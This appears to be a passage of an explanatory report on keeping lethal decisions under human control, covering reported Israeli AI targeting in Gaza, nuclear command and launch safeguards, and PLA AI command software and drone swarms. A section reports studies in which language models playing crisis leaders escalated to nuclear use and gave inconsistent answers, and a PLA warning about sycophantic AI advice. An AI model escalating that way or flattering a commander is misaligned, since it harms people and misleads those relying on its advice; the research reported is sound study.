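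Suppose 30 people are registered in a building and half the neighbourhood has fled. The software would estimate 15 people, which is under the limit. If all 30 have stayed and a displaced family of eight has joined them, the strike endangers 38. One source recalled bombing a house without knowing that several families were hiding there. The New York Times found that the military often relied on a crude model based mainly on phone use across a wide area.

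Information could also become outdated before a strike. One source described a target who came home at 8 pm but had moved elsewhere with his family by the time the air force bombed the building at 3 am, with two other families and their children inside.

Errors in identifying targets also make the limits on civilian deaths less meaningful. If 100 strikes each killed one marked man and five bystanders, the military would count 100 militants and 500 civilians. If ten of the men had been marked by mistake, the true figures would be 90 militants and 510 civilians, and 60 of those civilians would have died in strikes that killed no militant.

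### Who made the decisions

The order of 7 October delegated approvals in advance to people instead of machines, while keeping the main policy decisions at the top. A senior officer told The New York Times that Israel gave mid-ranking officers powers that senior commanders usually kept because it faced an existential threat and had to carry out thousands of strikes quickly. Strikes on Hamas leaders that put more than 100 civilians at risk still needed approval from senior officers.

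A mid-ranking officer could refuse an individual strike. But others had decided, for all strikes of that kind, that the army could bomb a junior fighter in his home and that up to 20 bystanders was an acceptable risk.

Commanders also set limits based on weapons supplies. Three of Abraham's sources said the army used only unguided bombs against junior targets, to save more expensive weapons. These bombs could bring down a whole house. One officer said the mass bombing of junior militants stopped after a week or two, mainly because commanders wanted to keep bombs for a possible war with Hezbollah, the armed group in Lebanon.

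One officer, however, said that when the number of attacks fell, he added about 1,200 people to the home-tracking system "totally of my own accord". He later thought this had been a serious decision, and said that "such decisions were not made at high levels". If his account is accurate, senior commanders controlled the permitted number of deaths more tightly than the list of people the military tracked.

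### The Israeli military's account

The IDF (2024) describes a longer process on a web page last updated in October 2026. A trained analyst must examine each suggestion independently, an authorised intelligence officer must approve the target, and an operational commander then decides whether to strike. The commander must weigh the military advantage against the expected civilian harm separately for each strike. The IDF calls Lavender a "general-purpose database" that links existing intelligence, and says that being listed in it is not enough to make someone a target.

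In its reply to the Guardian, with which +972 had shared the officers' accounts, the IDF said it does not use AI that identifies terrorist operatives or tries to predict whether a person is one (Fortune, 2024). It also denied having a policy of killing tens of thousands of people in their homes.

Many of these statements describe what the regulations require, while Abraham's sources describe what units did in the first weeks of the war. Both accounts could be true if units ignored the regulations or interpreted them loosely. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) notes that the IDF does not appear to deny using digital technology to produce targets on a large scale.

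The IDF's denial about prediction is harder to accept. In a 2023 lecture, the head of an Israeli military AI centre described a system that finds "dangerous people" by their similarity to known militants. "We rank the results and determine the threshold", he said, adding that people make the final decisions. He may have meant a different tool, or the IDF may not regard a similarity score as a prediction, but the IDF did not explain the discrepancy in its statement.

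The IDF and Abraham's sources also disagree about what the civilian limits meant. The IDF says its procedures require an officer to judge each strike, which would make a limit of 20 civilians only a ceiling. Abraham's sources describe the limit as a standing permission. Military records could help settle this if they showed how often officers refused strikes below the limit because the target was not important enough.

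The IDF told The Washington Post that the tools have, if anything, "minimized collateral damage", according to The Jerusalem Post. That is plausible when an analyst has time to use the extra information. But *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, a paper from the British defence think tank RUSI, judged that Israel had used AI more for speed than for accuracy. It also warned that nobody can fully test the reported claims without access to the systems.

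### What later evidence confirms

The New York Times investigation confirmed the looser civilian limits. The IDF acknowledged that its rules had changed but said it had always acted lawfully. The investigation gives less support to the most striking claims about Lavender. It described Lavender as a database of suspects' phone numbers and addresses, which is closer to the IDF's account, although six officers said such databases sometimes contained outdated information. Abraham's sources are still the main evidence for the 20-second check and the 90 percent sample.

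Human Rights Watch (2024) found that four digital tools used by the Israeli military relied on faulty data and inexact approximations. Airwars, a London group that monitors civilian harm, documented 136 strikes that each killed at least 15 people. The New York Times used this count to show the effect of Israel's looser rules for bombing Hamas fighters, according to Airwars' *Israel Loosened Its Rules to Bomb Hamas Fighters, Killing Many More Civilians*. The count does not separate strikes that began with a software recommendation from the rest.

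In June 2026, Rehak and Taylor Kate Woodcock, a researcher in international law, published a paper arguing that the use of Lavender leads to systematic violations of the law of war. They say that everyone above the chosen score becomes a target. The IDF disputes this, so their legal case depends partly on whether the reporting about Lavender is right.

In September 2026, Abraham and Rachel Szor presented *NAZA*, a documentary based on interviews with 24 anonymous Israeli military and intelligence sources. The title is Hebrew military shorthand for collateral damage. According to NewsX's *What Is 'NAZA'?* (2026), one source alleged that the army could approve a strike expected to kill up to 500 civilians for a single Hamas target, and the IDF called this allegation "completely false". Jewish News' *New documentary about IDF strikes in Gaza causes anger in Israel* reported that the IDF's spokesman,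 Effie Defrin, based his wider criticism on the promotional material and asked to see the whole film.

Raviv Drucker, an Israeli journalist who had seen the film, doubted that the directors could have verified such claims. Abraham replied that editors at the Guardian, which produced the film, had access to the raw material and that the filmmakers had checked the sources' identities and the cases. The film adds witnesses, but it isn't independent of the 2024 investigation because Abraham worked on both.

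The Times of Israel's *‘NAZA’ director accuses Israeli media of ignoring Gaza civilian deaths* (2026) also cites IDF officials' estimate that Israel killed two to three civilians for every militant. That average is well below the reported limits, as expected if the limits were maximums. But it covers the whole war, including ground fighting, so it does not show how often strikes in the first weeks came close to 15 or 20.

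### Investigating a strike or a policy

David Omand, a former head of the British intelligence agency GCHQ, warned against jumping to conclusions about Israel's systems without independent access to them. He told The National (2024) that if things were going wrong, it was because people had set the wrong rules, not because the machines were malfunctioning. The reported facts mostly fit his view. A system that marks too many people because its threshold is low may be working as its users set it, though bad training data or an outdated phone number would still be a fault in the system.

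A new investigation by +972 and Local Call reported that by August 2026 the military had examined only about 150 cases and that no senior officer had stood trial. This information comes from a summary in *Soykırımcı İsrail ordusu, yapay zeka sistemleri ile Gazze'deki kitlesel yıkımını*, an article by TRT Haber, a Turkish state broadcaster that is openly hostile to Israel. The summary also reports an allegation that people killed after the software had marked them were recorded as terrorists. If so, the records would hide mistakes that investigators need to find.

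Investigators who examine strikes one at a time could also miss the most important decisions. They might find that an officer confirmed the target was a man, estimated 15 civilian deaths and stayed within the limit of 20. The officer would have followed orders, and the case could end there. To judge whether the orders were lawful, they would have to question the people who set the limit, approved the use of Lavender and chose the score threshold.

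## Nuclear weapons: keeping the launch decision with people

Mid-ranking Israeli officers could approve strikes on houses in Gaza, but CSIS's *Nuclear Command and Civilian Control* explains that only the president can order the use of American nuclear weapons. Nuclear forces still rely heavily on machines. Satellites and radars detect missile launches, computers estimate whether these amount to an attack, and special networks carry warnings to leaders and orders to the forces. But governments have mostly kept people in charge of the launch order, even though an enemy might kill those people or destroy the weapons before they can decide.

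### The always/never problem

The American political scientist Peter Feaver called the central difficulty of nuclear command the "always/never" dilemma. The weapons should always launch when a legitimate leader orders it, and never otherwise. War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* explains why these aims conflict. Deterrence is usually thought to need guaranteed retaliation, even after a surprise attack, but leaders also want to rule out accidents and unauthorised launches.

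Specialists use "positive control" for measures that keep the weapons usable when ordered, and "negative control" for measures that prevent their use without an order. A second radio network for launch orders improves positive control. A lock that opens only with a code from headquarters improves negative control, but it makes the weapon unusable if the code never arrives.

Leaders must also choose who can launch. Under assertive control, they keep the decision at the top. Under delegative control, they pass it down to commanders closer to the weapons. Suppose an officer has a 1 in 1,000 chance of launching without an order, and a 1 in 100 chance of being dead or out of contact when a real order arrives. These invented figures show what happens when a second officer is added:

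| Arrangement | Launch without an order | No launch despite an order |
|---|---|---|
| One officer controls the weapon | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 |
| Two officers must both act | 1 in 1,000,000 | About 1 in 50 |
| Either of two officers can act | About 1 in 500 | 1 in 10,000 |

Requiring both officers to act makes a wrongful launch much less likely, but makes a failure to carry out a valid launch order somewhat more likely. Letting either officer act alone has the opposite effect. The figures hold only if the officers fail independently. A two-person rule protects less well against a convincing false alarm, which could deceive both officers at once.

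Soviet designers worked through similar questions, including how many people should take part in a launch decision. Podvig (2025) reports in *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents* that they wanted an unauthorised launch to be about as unlikely as a catastrophic collision with a large asteroid.

A paper on regional nuclear powers from the Institute for Security and Technology (2020) suggests that some states may loosen control as a conflict develops because they fear that an enemy's first strike would leave them unable to respond. Giles David Arceneaux, a political scientist at the University of Colorado, argues that giving lower-level commanders the ability to launch early in a crisis endangers stability, because more people could then start a nuclear war just when information is poor and everyone expects an attack.

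### Pre-delegation in the Cold War

In the 1950s, President Dwight Eisenhower gave some senior American commanders advance permission to use nuclear weapons in certain emergencies, such as an attack that left no time to reach him. He set the conditions, but he could not know exactly when or how a commander would act on them.

Eisenhower gave generals permission to use nuclear weapons under certain conditions, which is a clear counterexample to the claim that strategic decisions are always made at the top. It is weaker support for delegating those decisions to a machine, because the generals could still hold their fire if the conditions seemed to be met but something looked wrong.

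The Soviet Union controlled its early weapons more tightly. Specialist units stored warheads apart from the missiles and bombers that would carry them, and Soviet bombers did not carry nuclear weapons on patrol. But at sea, crews took custody of nuclear torpedoes and missiles in the late 1950s, long before Soviet weapons had electronic locks. The crews had no authority to fire without an order, but they were physically much more able to do so than a bomber crew whose weapons were in a depot. In the 1960s, Soviet planners assumed that the high command would have time in a crisis to delegate launch authority if necessary.

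### Which functions machines perform

Software can take over much of nuclear command without giving the order to launch. Early-warning software can recognise the heat of a rocket engine. Software can then combine satellite and radar data, estimate where the missiles will land, and prepare options for a response. Communications equipment can send an alarm or a valid order to hundreds of units at once.

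The Soviet procedure, as Podvig reconstructs it from memoirs and interviews, separated these functions from the decision:

1. Warning software classified an alarm as a single target, a group of targets or a massive launch. It passed at least some alarms up the chain automatically.
2. A duty officer at the General Staff checked the alarm and set up a conference call. The call probably had to include the Soviet leader, the defence minister and the chief of the General Staff.
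3. If they agreed, they used portable terminals, the "nuclear suitcases", to send a preliminary command. This enabled the communication channels to carry a launch order but did not launch anything.
4. They waited for confirmation of the attack, normally from nuclear explosions on Soviet territory.
5. They could then order a launch or decide not to respond.

The preliminary command eased the always/never problem. In peacetime, the system was physically unable to carry out a launch order, which protected against unauthorised use. In a crisis, leaders could make it ready on uncertain evidence because doing so did not yet commit them to a strike.

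The Soviet leader almost certainly could not order a nuclear launch alone, whereas an American president can. Both countries centralised the decision, but in the Soviet system at least two other people had a chance to object.

Newer forms of AI seem to have a modest role in American nuclear command so far. According to *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* (Scharre and Depp, 2026), using them there is a lower priority for the Pentagon than using AI for intelligence, planning and office work, although work on protecting nuclear command networks from cyberattack continues.

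Data fusion deserves more caution than routine communications. If software reduces thousands of signals to a 95 percent probability of attack, a president with ten minutes to decide has little chance to examine how the software reached that number. The estimate could largely determine the decision, even though the president would still make it.

### The false alarm of 1983

On the night of 26 September 1983, the Soviet Union's new early-warning satellites indicated that the United States had launched a missile, and a few minutes later that it had launched several. The alarm went automatically to higher command centres. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty at the satellite command centre, had his crew check the equipment and software, and they found no fault. But the picture from the satellite sensors showed no launch, and Petrov reported that the alarm was false.

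He had other reasons to doubt it. A real American attack would probably have begun with more than a handful of missiles, and a surprise attack seemed unlikely despite the tension that autumn. The satellite system had formally entered service only nine months earlier, and its operators knew that it could be wrong. Investigators reportedly later found that the software had misread the signal in difficult lighting.

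This is good evidence against letting that software order a launch. It had classified the signals as a missile attack without taking into account American strategy or its own poor record. Suppose such a system raises a false alarm one night in 1,000, while a real surprise attack comes one night in a million. About 1,000 of every 1,001 alarms would then be false. A modern program could include this calculation, but someone would have to estimate the chance of a real attack, which might change by the hour in a crisis.

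The popular account, in which Petrov alone prevented a nuclear war, goes further than the evidence. Podvig thinks the higher command centres would probably have recognised the alarm as false without him. Even if they had believed it, they would at most have sent the preliminary command and then waited for explosions that never came, so the procedure was also a safeguard against error.

Other incidents support this view. In January 1978, the commander of a radar site in the Soviet Far East ran a training program on the combat computer to impress a visiting official. The program showed a Chinese missile attack, and the alarm reached the General Staff. An army command centre cancelled it about seven minutes before the supposed impact. In March 1979, the system treated the path of an American missile used for calibration as a real attack. Neither alarm set off the launch procedure.

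In the mid-1970s, about 30 command centres of the Soviet missile forces received an automatic order to go on combat alert because of a technical fault. Only one obeyed. Staff at the others recognised the mistake and ignored the standard procedure. If the response had also been automatic, all of the centres would presumably have gone on alert.

According to Podvig, frequent faults had taught Soviet operators to distrust their equipment. Better sensors would produce fewer false alarms, but they could weaken that distrust. An officer whose system has been right for 20 years may accept its first mistake, much as the Patriot crew in 2003 accepted the computer's misidentification of the British Tornado.

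### Perimeter, the Soviet "dead hand"

The Soviet Union built the Perimeter system in case an attack destroyed its leadership. The system uses command missiles, which carry radio transmitters instead of warheads. As they fly, these missiles send the launch order directly to missile silos, bypassing headquarters that may have been destroyed.

A reserve command post could start the process only if the leaders had already sent the preliminary command. The post also had to confirm nuclear explosions and establish that it had lost both the leadership and the General Staff's central command post.

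Outsiders do not know how much freedom the people in that post had. In the version known as the "dead hand", a computer would launch the missiles once the conditions held, perhaps with no human involved. Podvig found that Soviet documents from the 1980s discuss an automatic mode, which the government would have switched on in a period of danger and announced to the enemy. The same documents show that the idea lacked support among the leadership and that the system never operated that way. Someone in the chain of command would still have had to assess the situation. Russia may have changed the arrangement since the Soviet period.

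Two of Perimeter's developers nevertheless made a serious argument for delegation. They told Wired, in an article quoted in WarfareSims' *Perimeter, again*, that the system was meant to restrain Soviet leaders. They argued that a leader who expects to die within ten minutes may feel forced to launch on a doubtful alarm. If retaliation is certain anyway, the leader can wait to find out whether the alarm is real.

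The argument is convincing support for a protected command post and a reliable way to send orders, but not for having a computer make the decision. Three officers in a bunker could give the leader the same reassurance, provided the leader believed they would carry out the order.

A government that wanted to frighten an opponent might do so more effectively with a machine than with those officers. Fakti.bg's *Artificial intelligence can make nuclear threats more convincing* describes an experiment by Joshua Schwartz and Michael Horowitz with more than 100 British members of Parliament and over 1,000 citizens. In the scenario, Russia attacks Estonia and threatens a nuclear strike if NATO intervenes. Some participants read that people would decide whether to launch the strike, and others read that an automated system would launch it upon detecting an intervention.

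With the automated threat, the citizens were over 13 percent more likely to believe that Russia would use nuclear weapons. The members of Parliament were about 9 percent more likely to favour withdrawing from Estonia's defence. Most participants did not change their position, and a survey cannot reproduce a real crisis. But the result suggests why a government might automate a threat, or falsely claim that it had. A leader's ability to reconsider at the last moment makes a threat less credible, but it also allows the leader to avoid a war started by mistake.

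### The cost in time and exposure

Leaving the launch decision to a few leaders takes time. A missile takes roughly 30 minutes to fly between the United States and Russia. If analysts need six minutes to confirm an attack, staff need four to reach the president, and crews need five to receive an order and launch, the president has 15 minutes to decide. If a submarine fired the missile from closer in and it arrived in 12 minutes, there would not be time even for those steps. A machine that gave the order itself could just manage to launch in time by skipping the call to the president and the deliberation, but nobody would have been able to question the alarm it acted on.

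The Soviet Union had less warning of an attack than the United States because it lacked radars near its opponent's territory. Its satellites could independently confirm an attack but added little time for a decision. ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI*, a conversation with two former US officials, includes the claim that Russia needs an automated nuclear chain of command while the United States does not. The shorter warning time is one argument for this claim, but Soviet planners drew a different conclusion from it.

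In the late 1960s, the Soviet Union decided that its forces should be able to absorb an attack and then retaliate. It put missiles in hardened silos, added backup command centres and stopped trying to decide whether to launch before the first explosion. Under the assumptions in one Soviet document, only about 15 percent of mobile missile launchers would survive, but these could still destroy 80 targets in the United States. From the early 1980s, the Soviet Union also prepared to launch during an attack, though still after the first explosions.

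This gave leaders more time to be sure, but they had to accept that the enemy's weapons would land first and destroy much of their own force. It also did little to protect the leaders themselves. An enemy that can kill three people and cut the lines to their successors might prevent retaliation altogether, and a highly centralised system makes such an attack more tempting. Perimeter and the backup centres were a response to this risk, as Eisenhower's advance permissions had been in the United States.

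Russia's published doctrine now allows for a faster response. In the 2020 version, Russia reserves the right to use nuclear weapons after reliable data show that ballistic missiles are on their way to Russia or its allies. The 2024 version adds a massive launch of aircraft and other aerospace weapons as grounds for nuclear use. This wording would permit a launch on warning data alone. Podvig thinks it may be meant partly to make attackers less certain, and that Russia's basic procedures have probably not changed.

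### Pledges of human control

In its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the Pentagon's main public statement of nuclear policy, the United States committed to keeping a human in the loop for nuclear decisions. Britain and France joined it in taking that position the same year. In the defence authorisation act for fiscal 2025, Congress also included the principle that carrying out a president's nuclear decisions should involve human action.

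In November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden of the United States and Xi Jinping of China affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Scharre and Depp call China's public agreement a valuable first step. In October 2026, India told a UN committee that it supports "the principle that the decision to use nuclear weapons should be taken by humans", according to News India Times' *India Pushes For "Human-in-the-Loop" AI Controls and Legal No-First-Use Pledges* (2026).

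*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) counts seven of the nine nuclear-armed states, including Russia and Pakistan, as having promised human control "in some form". The other two are Israel and North Korea. A diplomat's statement and a domestic law can both count as a promise, so the total does not show how firmly each state is bound.

In December 2025, the UN General Assembly adopted a resolution calling for exclusive human control over nuclear command systems. According to Pravda.Ru's *Russia, China, and US Discuss Human Control Over Nuclear AI* (2026), the nuclear-armed states objected that its vague language could restrict military development, and none of them supported it. The Russian news site also cites a South China Morning Post report that the United States, Russia and China discussed an agreement on human control around their summit in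 Shenzhen in November 2026.

At that summit, Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin repeated that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought". They also promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks, but set no date and made no arms-control commitments (Renshaw and Hunnicutt, 2026, *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit*). Even a dialogue would be a change for China, which has long resisted formal nuclear talks because its arsenal is much smaller than those of the United States and Russia.

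A pledge would be hard to verify because inspectors can count silos in satellite pictures but cannot see whether software inside a command post only displays an alarm or also acts on it. Pravda.Ru mentions proposals to keep launch systems physically separate from networks that run AI. Under these proposals, data would pass to command centres through one-way links with a human operator, and a launch would need two people with mechanical keys. A state could install these safeguards for its own benefit even if nobody else could check them.

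### Language models as crisis leaders

Researchers have begun to test what language models recommend in nuclear crises. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three models (GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash) play the leaders of two rival nuclear powers. They played 329 turns over 21 games. Each turn, both sides announced an intention and secretly chose an action, which could differ from what they had announced. The options ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.

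At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 percent of the games, or 20 of 21. In 76 percent, at least one threatened a strategic nuclear strike. Each model played 14 sides, counting both sides of a game against its own copy:

| Model | Used tactical nuclear weapons | Threatened a strategic strike | Reached all-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
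| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

In both cases, GPT-5.2 chose a very high level of escalation but not all-out war. The simulation, which sometimes replaced a player's action with a more extreme one to imitate accidents, then changed the choice to all-out war. Gemini deliberately chose all-out war once. No model chose any of the eight options for making concessions, even when it was losing.

GPT-5.2 played six sides in games without a deadline and used tactical nuclear weapons as only one of them. It played eight sides in games with a deadline and used the weapons as all eight. A model that looks restrained in a slow safety test may therefore behave differently when it is about to lose. However, the games with deadlines used different scenarios from those without, so Payne could not fully separate the effect of time pressure from other differences between the scenarios.

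Jensen and colleagues used a different method and found far less nuclear use. They asked eight American and Chinese models to choose among fixed options in 151 scenarios written by experts, 76 of them about escalation. By varying the country and wording, they produced 9,514 prompts and gave each one to every model five times, collecting 380,560 responses. In the escalation scenarios, the models chose to threaten or use nuclear weapons in 8 to 23 percent of responses, depending on the model. They chose to use them in less than 2 percent.

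Part of the gap between 95 and 2 percent arises because the first is a share of games and the second is a share of single answers. Payne's games averaged about 16 turns, or 31 decisions by the two sides together. If each decision independently had a 2 percent chance of nuclear use, about 47 percent of such games would include it at least once. The rest of the gap probably comes from the set-up, in which Payne's models faced an opponent over many turns, had to win or lose, and received prompts that described some opportunities as unlikely to come again.

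The framing of a request can affect whether a language model recommends a nuclear strike. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) gave nine language models a board game in which only their side had nuclear weapons and launching them was always the winning move. Several models refused to answer when asked directly about a nuclear strike, but all nine played the game. According to Jensen and colleagues, some of them recommended a strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese instead of English.

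These percentages are not estimates of how often a state would use nuclear weapons. A real leader would face advisers, allies, military officers and the prospect of dying in the war, while losing a game has no consequences for a model. The players in the game also have no 80-year history of avoiding nuclear use against each other. Neither Payne nor Jensen and colleagues gave human experts the same scenarios, so it is unclear how much more aggressive the models were than people would have been. An earlier study of a US–China crisis compared the two and found that models could be more aggressive than national security experts, but it included no nuclear options.

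The experiments are more useful as a warning about taking advice from language models. No government has announced a plan to let one order a launch, but a staff officer might ask one to assess a crisis or compare responses. Jensen and colleagues found that the models gave the same answer in all five runs for only 43 percent of the escalation prompts. For 24 percent, a model recommended a nuclear threat or strike in some runs and a non-nuclear response in others. An officer who asked only once would see a confident answer, with no sign that another run might contradict it.

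## China's armed forces and Party control

In 2024 China affirmed that humans should control the use of nuclear weapons, and its military newspaper repeatedly applies the same rule to command in general. The People's Liberation Army (PLA) is the army of the Chinese Communist Party, not of the Chinese state, and the Party keeps decisions at the top to ensure the army's loyalty as well as to direct it in war.

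The PLA has not fought a major war since 1979, so no recent campaign shows how its arrangements work in combat. The public evidence is mainly official writing, purchase requests and demonstrations on state television.

### Two leaders and a committee

Xi Jinping heads the PLA as chairman of the Central Military Commission, the Party body that commands it. Lower down, a unit typically has two leaders: a commander who directs operations and a political commissar who is responsible for loyalty, morale and personnel. Both belong to the unit's Party committee, which oversees its major decisions.

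Both leaders must accept the result of any committee vote, according to a paper on the ground forces' political officers by T2COM (2025), a US Army command. In an emergency, either leader can decide alone but must later submit the decision to the committee for review.

Suppose a battalion commander spots an enemy missile launcher that will drive off in ten minutes. The emergency rule lets him fire without asking the Party committee, but if the launcher turns out to be a decoy, or the strike kills villagers, he must defend a decision he made alone. If he waits for the committee and the launcher escapes, he shares the blame with its members. The rule therefore saves time only if officers expect the committee to forgive honest mistakes.

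Having both a commander and a commissar makes disloyalty harder, because a commander who wanted to turn his troops against the Party would have to win over the commissar or get rid of him. It also conflicts with the PLA's own doctrine. *The Transformation of the Chinese People’s Liberation Army into a ‘World-class Military’*, a study by the German foreign-policy institute SWP, finds that Xi's centralisation of decisions and insistence on Party discipline run counter to the mission command that PLA doctrine prescribes.

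### The "Five Incapables"

The PLA has also criticised its own officers for years. It uses the slogan "Five Incapables" to describe some officers who cannot judge a situation, understand their superiors' intent, make an operational decision, deploy their troops or deal with the unexpected. Dennis Blasko, a retired American officer who studies such slogans, told a US congressional commission that official appraisals since 2006 had doubted the PLA's ability to win a modern war. Later appraisals questioned the combat leadership of "some" leaders and the army's loyalty to the Party.

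According to an article in War on the Rocks, these assessments go up to the Central Military Commission, and official media report many of them in Chinese for domestic readers. That makes them more credible than claims meant to impress foreigners. But "some" officers could mean a tenth of them or half, and senior leaders may exaggerate the problem to press for harder training.

AI could help a weak captain by suggesting a sensible plan, or it could let a general follow and direct the captain's company from hundreds of kilometres away. The general's closer control would suit the Party, but the captain might then never learn to decide for himself. Both options look quicker than waiting for better officers, since SWP expects the PLA to master joint operations only after a generational change among its commanders.

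A drone that can operate on its own is most useful when jamming cuts the general's link to it, but neither the Party committee nor the political commissar can then stop it. If it sinks a neutral ship, the Party may face a crisis that none of its leaders chose.

### What Chinese military writers would delegate

The Star's *China's military warns that AI cannot replace human decision-making on battlefield* (2025) describes a New Year's Eve article in PLA Daily, the official newspaper of the Central Military Commission, that limited AI to supporting commanders with data analysis, simulation and planning and left decisions to them. The PLA Daily article argued that people can respond to a changing battle and exploit an enemy's weaknesses, whereas AI works within limits that its algorithms set in advance.

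Despite this cautious division of labour, the PLA sees AI, especially in command decisions, as an opportunity to challenge the military dominance of the United States and NATO, according to *Command Confrontation* (Kania, 2025).

In *China's Military Says AI Can't Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That*, Lim (2026), a political scientist in Tokyo, measured how often PLA Daily says that commanders have final authority over AI by searching more than 145,000 articles for combinations of keywords. The number of articles saying this explicitly rose from 45 in 2018 to 153 in 2025. Over the same period, articles mentioning AI or unmanned systems rose from 967 to 2,513. The share of those articles that affirmed commanders' authority grew from about 4.7 to 6.1 percent, so most of the increase reflects more coverage of AI and unmanned systems.

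The usual argument in PLA Daily is that only a human commander can bear responsibility for war. In Lim's count, operational language outnumbered language about Party control by more than 20 to one. The Party's interest could still matter, because professional and political control overlap in the PLA and an article can serve the Party without mentioning it. PLA Daily publishes nothing without official permission, so the counts are good evidence of the authorised position but not of what officers believe or do.

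PLA Daily has also warned about "sycophancy", the tendency of AI models to produce answers that please the user. Its article, which the South China Morning Post reported on in June 2026, said that such a model could confirm a choice the commander had already made and leave out the alternatives. The risk would be especially high for an officer whose staff rarely disagree with him.

### Faster decisions at the front

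Since July 2026, PLA Daily has also argued for giving frontline commanders more freedom. DroneXL's *China's PLA Studies Ukraine's Delta, but Its Officers Still Ask First* (2026) describes at least four such articles. The first, on July 30, argued that dispersed units without current orders must decide for themselves how to carry out their superior's intent. Another, on October 18, blamed missed opportunities in recent wars on rigid command that made troops seek approval "level by level".

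If three levels of command each take four minutes to approve a strike, a launcher moving at 40 km/h will have travelled 8 km by the time permission arrives. Shi Jiading and Zhao Lin, writing in October, added that large, fixed headquarters are easy to find and hit. A unit that already has the authority to act can keep fighting after it loses its headquarters.

Shi and Zhao want units at the front to gain extra powers of decision, without having to ask, whenever a threat appears suddenly, and to give them up when the situation calms down. On November 2, two researchers from the PLA's Air Force Research Institute made a related point, using Ukraine's Delta system as an example. They wrote that troops with shared target data need not ask permission again if the target is inside their assigned area and they already have delegated authority.

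Both proposals are forms of pre-delegation and depend on the conditions that trigger them. A unit commander who can declare a sudden threat himself can widen his own authority, but if headquarters has to declare it, the unit must wait for a message, which the rule was meant to avoid. A measurable trigger, such as a missile on radar or ten minutes without contact, would reduce this problem but could not cover every case.

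Shi and Zhao's proposal would keep strategic and campaign-level operations under central command. It concerns how much freedom officers should have, and a captain's permission to fire does not extend to a drone. American analysts doubt that the Party will let even the officers decide, according to DroneXL.

### What the PLA is trying to buy

Purchase requests show more concretely what Chinese units want from software. For *China's Military AI Wish List* (2026), Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) drew on more than 9,000 AI-related requests that the PLA published in 2023 and 2024.

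Many requests concerned decision-support systems. At the strategic level, the PLA wanted software that would collect news, social media and business data and predict political events. At the tactical level, it asked for software to automatically match intelligence from several sources by target location. One request was for a system to control more than 80 aircraft at once over distances of more than 200 miles (320 km). Probasco and colleagues note that such software can also centralise command, since one headquarters could coordinate many weapons. They think the PLA wants such software partly because it does not trust its officers' judgement.

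Most of the targeting requests in the study concerned finding, fixing and tracking targets, and a few concerned assessing damage. This fits the official line that people decide when to fire, but it is weak evidence because the study left out classified documents and largely set aside requests for robots and autonomous vehicles, where software that opens fire would be most likely to appear.

Other requests suggest how AI could strengthen political control. One was for a tool to screen the online activity of thousands of people, and another was for a tool to score "personnel" by the risky websites they had registered on. It is unclear whether the PLA meant to watch its own members, civilians or both. Much of the PLA's interest was in gambling, loans and pornography, which can expose a soldier to blackmail, so the purpose may have been ordinary security rather than a search for disloyal officers.

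A request also does not mean that a working weapon exists. Most of the requests had small budgets and deadlines of three to six months, which suggests experiments, and the CSET researchers could not tell which ones produced anything the PLA adopted. A later request, described in Emerging Technology Observatory's *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*, was for a command system for groups of unmanned vehicles that would use a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Reuters reviewed patents and procurement records, in a report carried by BusinessWorld, but could not establish whether companies had built all the products. How much of this technology the PLA has deployed is a state secret.

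### Swarms and command software on display

China displayed some finished hardware at its military parade in September 2025. According to The Decoder's *Thousands of procurement documents show how China's army wants to weaponize AI*, the parade included unmanned ground vehicles, underwater drones and autonomous combat aircraft meant to fly beside crewed jets. Demonstrations in 2026 showed in more detail how such machines might work together.

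Asia Society's *PLA Watch 14* (2026) dates state television's report on a swarm from the PLA's National University of Defence Technology to January 20. NDTV's *Chinese Army Showcases 200-Drone Swarm Controlled By Single Operator* gives the fullest English account. In March, state television showed the Atlas swarm, made by the state-owned China Electronics Technology Group Corporation (CETC). Report's *China unveils 96-unit Atlas drone swarm system* (2026) describes it.

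The same university has developed software it calls a digital chief of staff. The table's claims about it come from Alexander Ageev, writing on a Russian military news site, and nobody has verified them independently. The last row comes from CASAWI's *World’s First AI Military Commander Developed and Confined in a Chinese Lab*.

| System | What its developers showed or claimed | What is still unknown |
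|---|---|---|
| University swarm | One soldier controls more than 200 drones, which divide up scouting, jamming, decoy and attack roles and replan their routes under interference | Whether the soldier approves each target |
| Atlas | One operator controls up to 96 drones; the swarm picked out a command vehicle among three similar targets | How often it picks the wrong one |
| Digital chief of staff | Decisions came 43 percent faster in simulated landings, with over 90 percent accuracy under jamming | Whether the 43 percent refers to the software alone or to officers using it |
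| AI "commander" | It makes all the top-level decisions in simulated campaigns | Whether it would be any use outside the laboratory |

One operator can give a drone swarm a task and perhaps stop it, but cannot check every attack in a fast operation. If a person spent 15 seconds approving a target for each drone, 96 drones would take 24 minutes and 200 would take 50. An Atlas vehicle launches a drone every three seconds and can empty its 48 tubes in under two and a half minutes.

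A correct choice among three vehicles is also a weak test, because a random guess would succeed a third of the time. Repeated trials with decoys, smoke and civilian vehicles would be more informative.

CETC has made conflicting claims about how independent its drones are. Foreign Policy Research Institute's *China's Civil-Military Drone Fusion* (2026) quotes a 2026 television report in which the company's engineers said the drones could complete a mission with "zero signal" and without human control. But according to Global Times' *Drone swarm tech valued by both defense and civilian sectors*, one of CETC's institutes listed unsolved problems in September, including inventing new tactics against an enemy, recognising small targets in cluttered surroundings and coordinating different kinds of machines. The institute also warned that a swarm can look impressive without being effective in combat.

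Both claims could be true if the engineers meant that the drones can finish a task someone set before launch. Under the Pentagon's definition, such a swarm would be an autonomous weapon system if it also selected which vehicles to hit. A commander could still make the final decision, as PLA Daily requires, by ordering the launch, but would then have little say over individual targets.

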